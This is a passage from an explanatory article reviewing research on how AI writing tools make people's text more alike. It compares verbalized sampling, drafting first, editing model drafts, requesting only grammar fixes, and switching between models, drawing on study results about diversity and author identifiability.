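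In creative writing tasks, the method made a model's output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. After preference training, Tulu 3's poems scored about 11% on diversity with direct requests and about 30% with this method, compared with 45% for the base model. People who rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a four-point scale also noticed the difference.

| | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
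|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five at once, so the probabilities added little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request did better than the original verbalized sampling prompt on simple questions with many correct answers. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% when it was just asked to list every answer and 78% with the verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. The questions required short answers, so verbalized sampling may still help with stories and poems. But people who want variety may do just as well by asking for a long list.

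These experiments measured variety only within a model's output. Whether the method would make different people's writing more varied depends on which options they choose. In the earlier example, a preference-trained model gave two bank customers the same opening about half the time. If both customers instead see all three openings, and 80% of customers pick the most familiar one while 10% pick each of the others, the two will match 66% of the time. Showing people more options could therefore make their complaints more alike if they share the same tastes. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, giving writers access to five story ideas instead of one did not clearly increase variety.

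Software could avoid this by choosing an answer at random for each person. The complaints would then vary more, but they wouldn't preserve anyone's voice, because the differences would be unrelated to the customers. The furious customer might receive the apologetic version.

The loss in quality seems modest. Zhang and colleagues found that the poems were comparable in quality to those from other methods. The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially with smaller models, but larger models avoided the drop when prompted to reason first or to give their answers over several turns. The user also has to read several drafts instead of one. Rewording requests may not close the gap with human writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites a study of 2,200 admissions essays in which people's essays still added more new ideas than GPT-4's after the researchers tried different prompts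 and settings.

### Drafting first

Writing a draft before opening a chatbot seems sensible, because it settles the main points and gives the model the writer's own words to work with. The story writers in Jo and Raghavan's trial planned their plots before they could use a chatbot, and their final wording converged very little. But everyone in that trial planned first, so it can't show whether planning limited the convergence.

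Drafting first can also take longer than writing without a model. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, most participants started by writing on their own. Participants took 22.5 minutes on average with no model, 27.8 with limited access and 30.4 with unlimited access. The extra time may have gone into improving the essays, but people who expect a chatbot to save them time may not keep drafting first.

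Writing the first draft oneself does little to prevent convergence if the model then rewrites it completely. The polishing experiments all began with human drafts, and polishing usually made them more alike. Drafting first probably helps more if the writer uses the model only for advice. In Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, light users wrote essays similar to those of people without a model, though they chose how much to rely on it.

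Many people do the reverse and edit a model's draft until it sounds like them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* tested this with 81 people on tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some tasks, participants listed a few details, received a draft of about 150 words and edited it for at least two minutes. They wrote the other texts entirely themselves. The researchers compared the texts using LUAR, an embedding model trained to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author.

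Editing restored some individuality. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable", cut flowery phrases, switched to British spelling and added religious language to eulogies. Even apparent typos and irregular punctuation made the texts more recognisably theirs. The edited texts varied more from person to person than the model's drafts (by 0.69 standard deviations), but much less than the texts people wrote alone (by 1.42). By this rough measure, editing recovered about a third of the variety missing from the model's drafts.

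The writers didn't notice what remained of the model's style. They rated their edited texts as true to their own style as the ones they had written alone, even though the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to theirs. LUAR may be measuring habits that people don't consider part of their voice. The study may also underestimate how close the writers came to their own style, because it measured each person's style from only two unaided texts, written for different tasks. But if people can't notice what remains of the model's style, telling them to edit until the text sounds right won't remove it.

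Participants also found editing a model's draft somewhat easier and quicker than writing alone, which makes it tempting. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would rather edit a model's draft in future, even for personal writing, while 20 preferred to write without AI.

### Asking for narrow edits

Correcting only grammar and spelling preserves far more of a writer's style than a general rewrite does. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to recognise authors from their past writing, then tested whether the programs could still recognise them in new texts that a model had edited. The writers included 50 bloggers and 20 employees of the energy company Enron, all writing long before chatbots.

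One program, which relied on short sequences of letters and words, identified the right blogger for 81% of the original posts. Its accuracy fell to 76% after grammar and spelling corrections, and to 42.5% after a model rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism. For the Enron emails, accuracy fell from 94% to 90% after corrections, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and to 65% after heavy rewriting.

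Heavy rewriting reduced LUAR's accuracy even more, from 81.5% to 15% for the blogs and from 71% to 19% for the emails. A conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, reduced it by only 15 percentage points on the blogs. Even when asked to preserve the author's voice, the model removed most of what LUAR relied on, which is consistent with the mixed results of tone-preserving requests in other studies.

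As with van Nuenen's matching test, part of this loss could come from a change in average style. But Malik and Awan also found that the rewritten texts became harder to tell apart, which points to convergence. Some individuality survived. Given eight rewritten posts by the same person, LUAR could pick the author out of 20 bloggers about half the time, compared with 5% for random guessing and 100% when given eight original posts.

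The main experiments used a very small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash did nearly as much damage when they rewrote the texts heavily, so the effect of heavy rewriting isn't limited to small models. But larger models may change more when asked for light edits, as Abdulhai and colleagues found with "minimal edits". It is probably safer to ask only for grammar and spelling corrections, and to check that even these haven't changed the meaning.

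As with the bank customers' complaints, the drawback is that the writer gives up most of the model's help, such as putting points in a clearer order. That may be too much to give up in a complaint, but probably not in a letter to a friend.

### Switching models

Using different models should make people's wording more varied, because each model has its own favourite phrases. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open-weight models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. For each pair of poems, they divided the number of distinct content words in both by the number in either. Poems by one model on the same subject and in the same form shared more words than poems by a random mix of models.

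Some habits were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26–53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Other habits were shared across families. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and most of the frequent openings occurred in at least two families. Asked for a haiku about prison, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and another, from a different company, with "Cold steel walls confine".

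Switching models can make two people's writing less alike only where the models differ. If two people each get a poem from a model that uses "plea" in 40% of its poems, both poems will contain the word 16% of the time. If one of them switches to a model that uses it in 2%, this falls to less than 1%. But if every model uses "light" in at least 40% of its poems, both poems will contain that word at least 16% of the time, whichever models the two people choose. This fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies differ more in wording than in meaning.

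No one chose or edited the models' poems, and a haiku allows much less variety than a long email. So although the study shows that a mix of models produces more varied text, it doesn't test whether a mix of users would.

Switching also makes a group's writing more varied only if its members use different models at the same time. If a whole office moves from one chatbot to another, everyone's emails will change, but they may be just as alike as before. If colleagues choose separately among three equally popular chatbots, any two of them still have a one-in-three chance of picking the same one. Each person also has to learn a new tool and may lose the preferences saved in the old one, which would reduce the benefits of personalisation.
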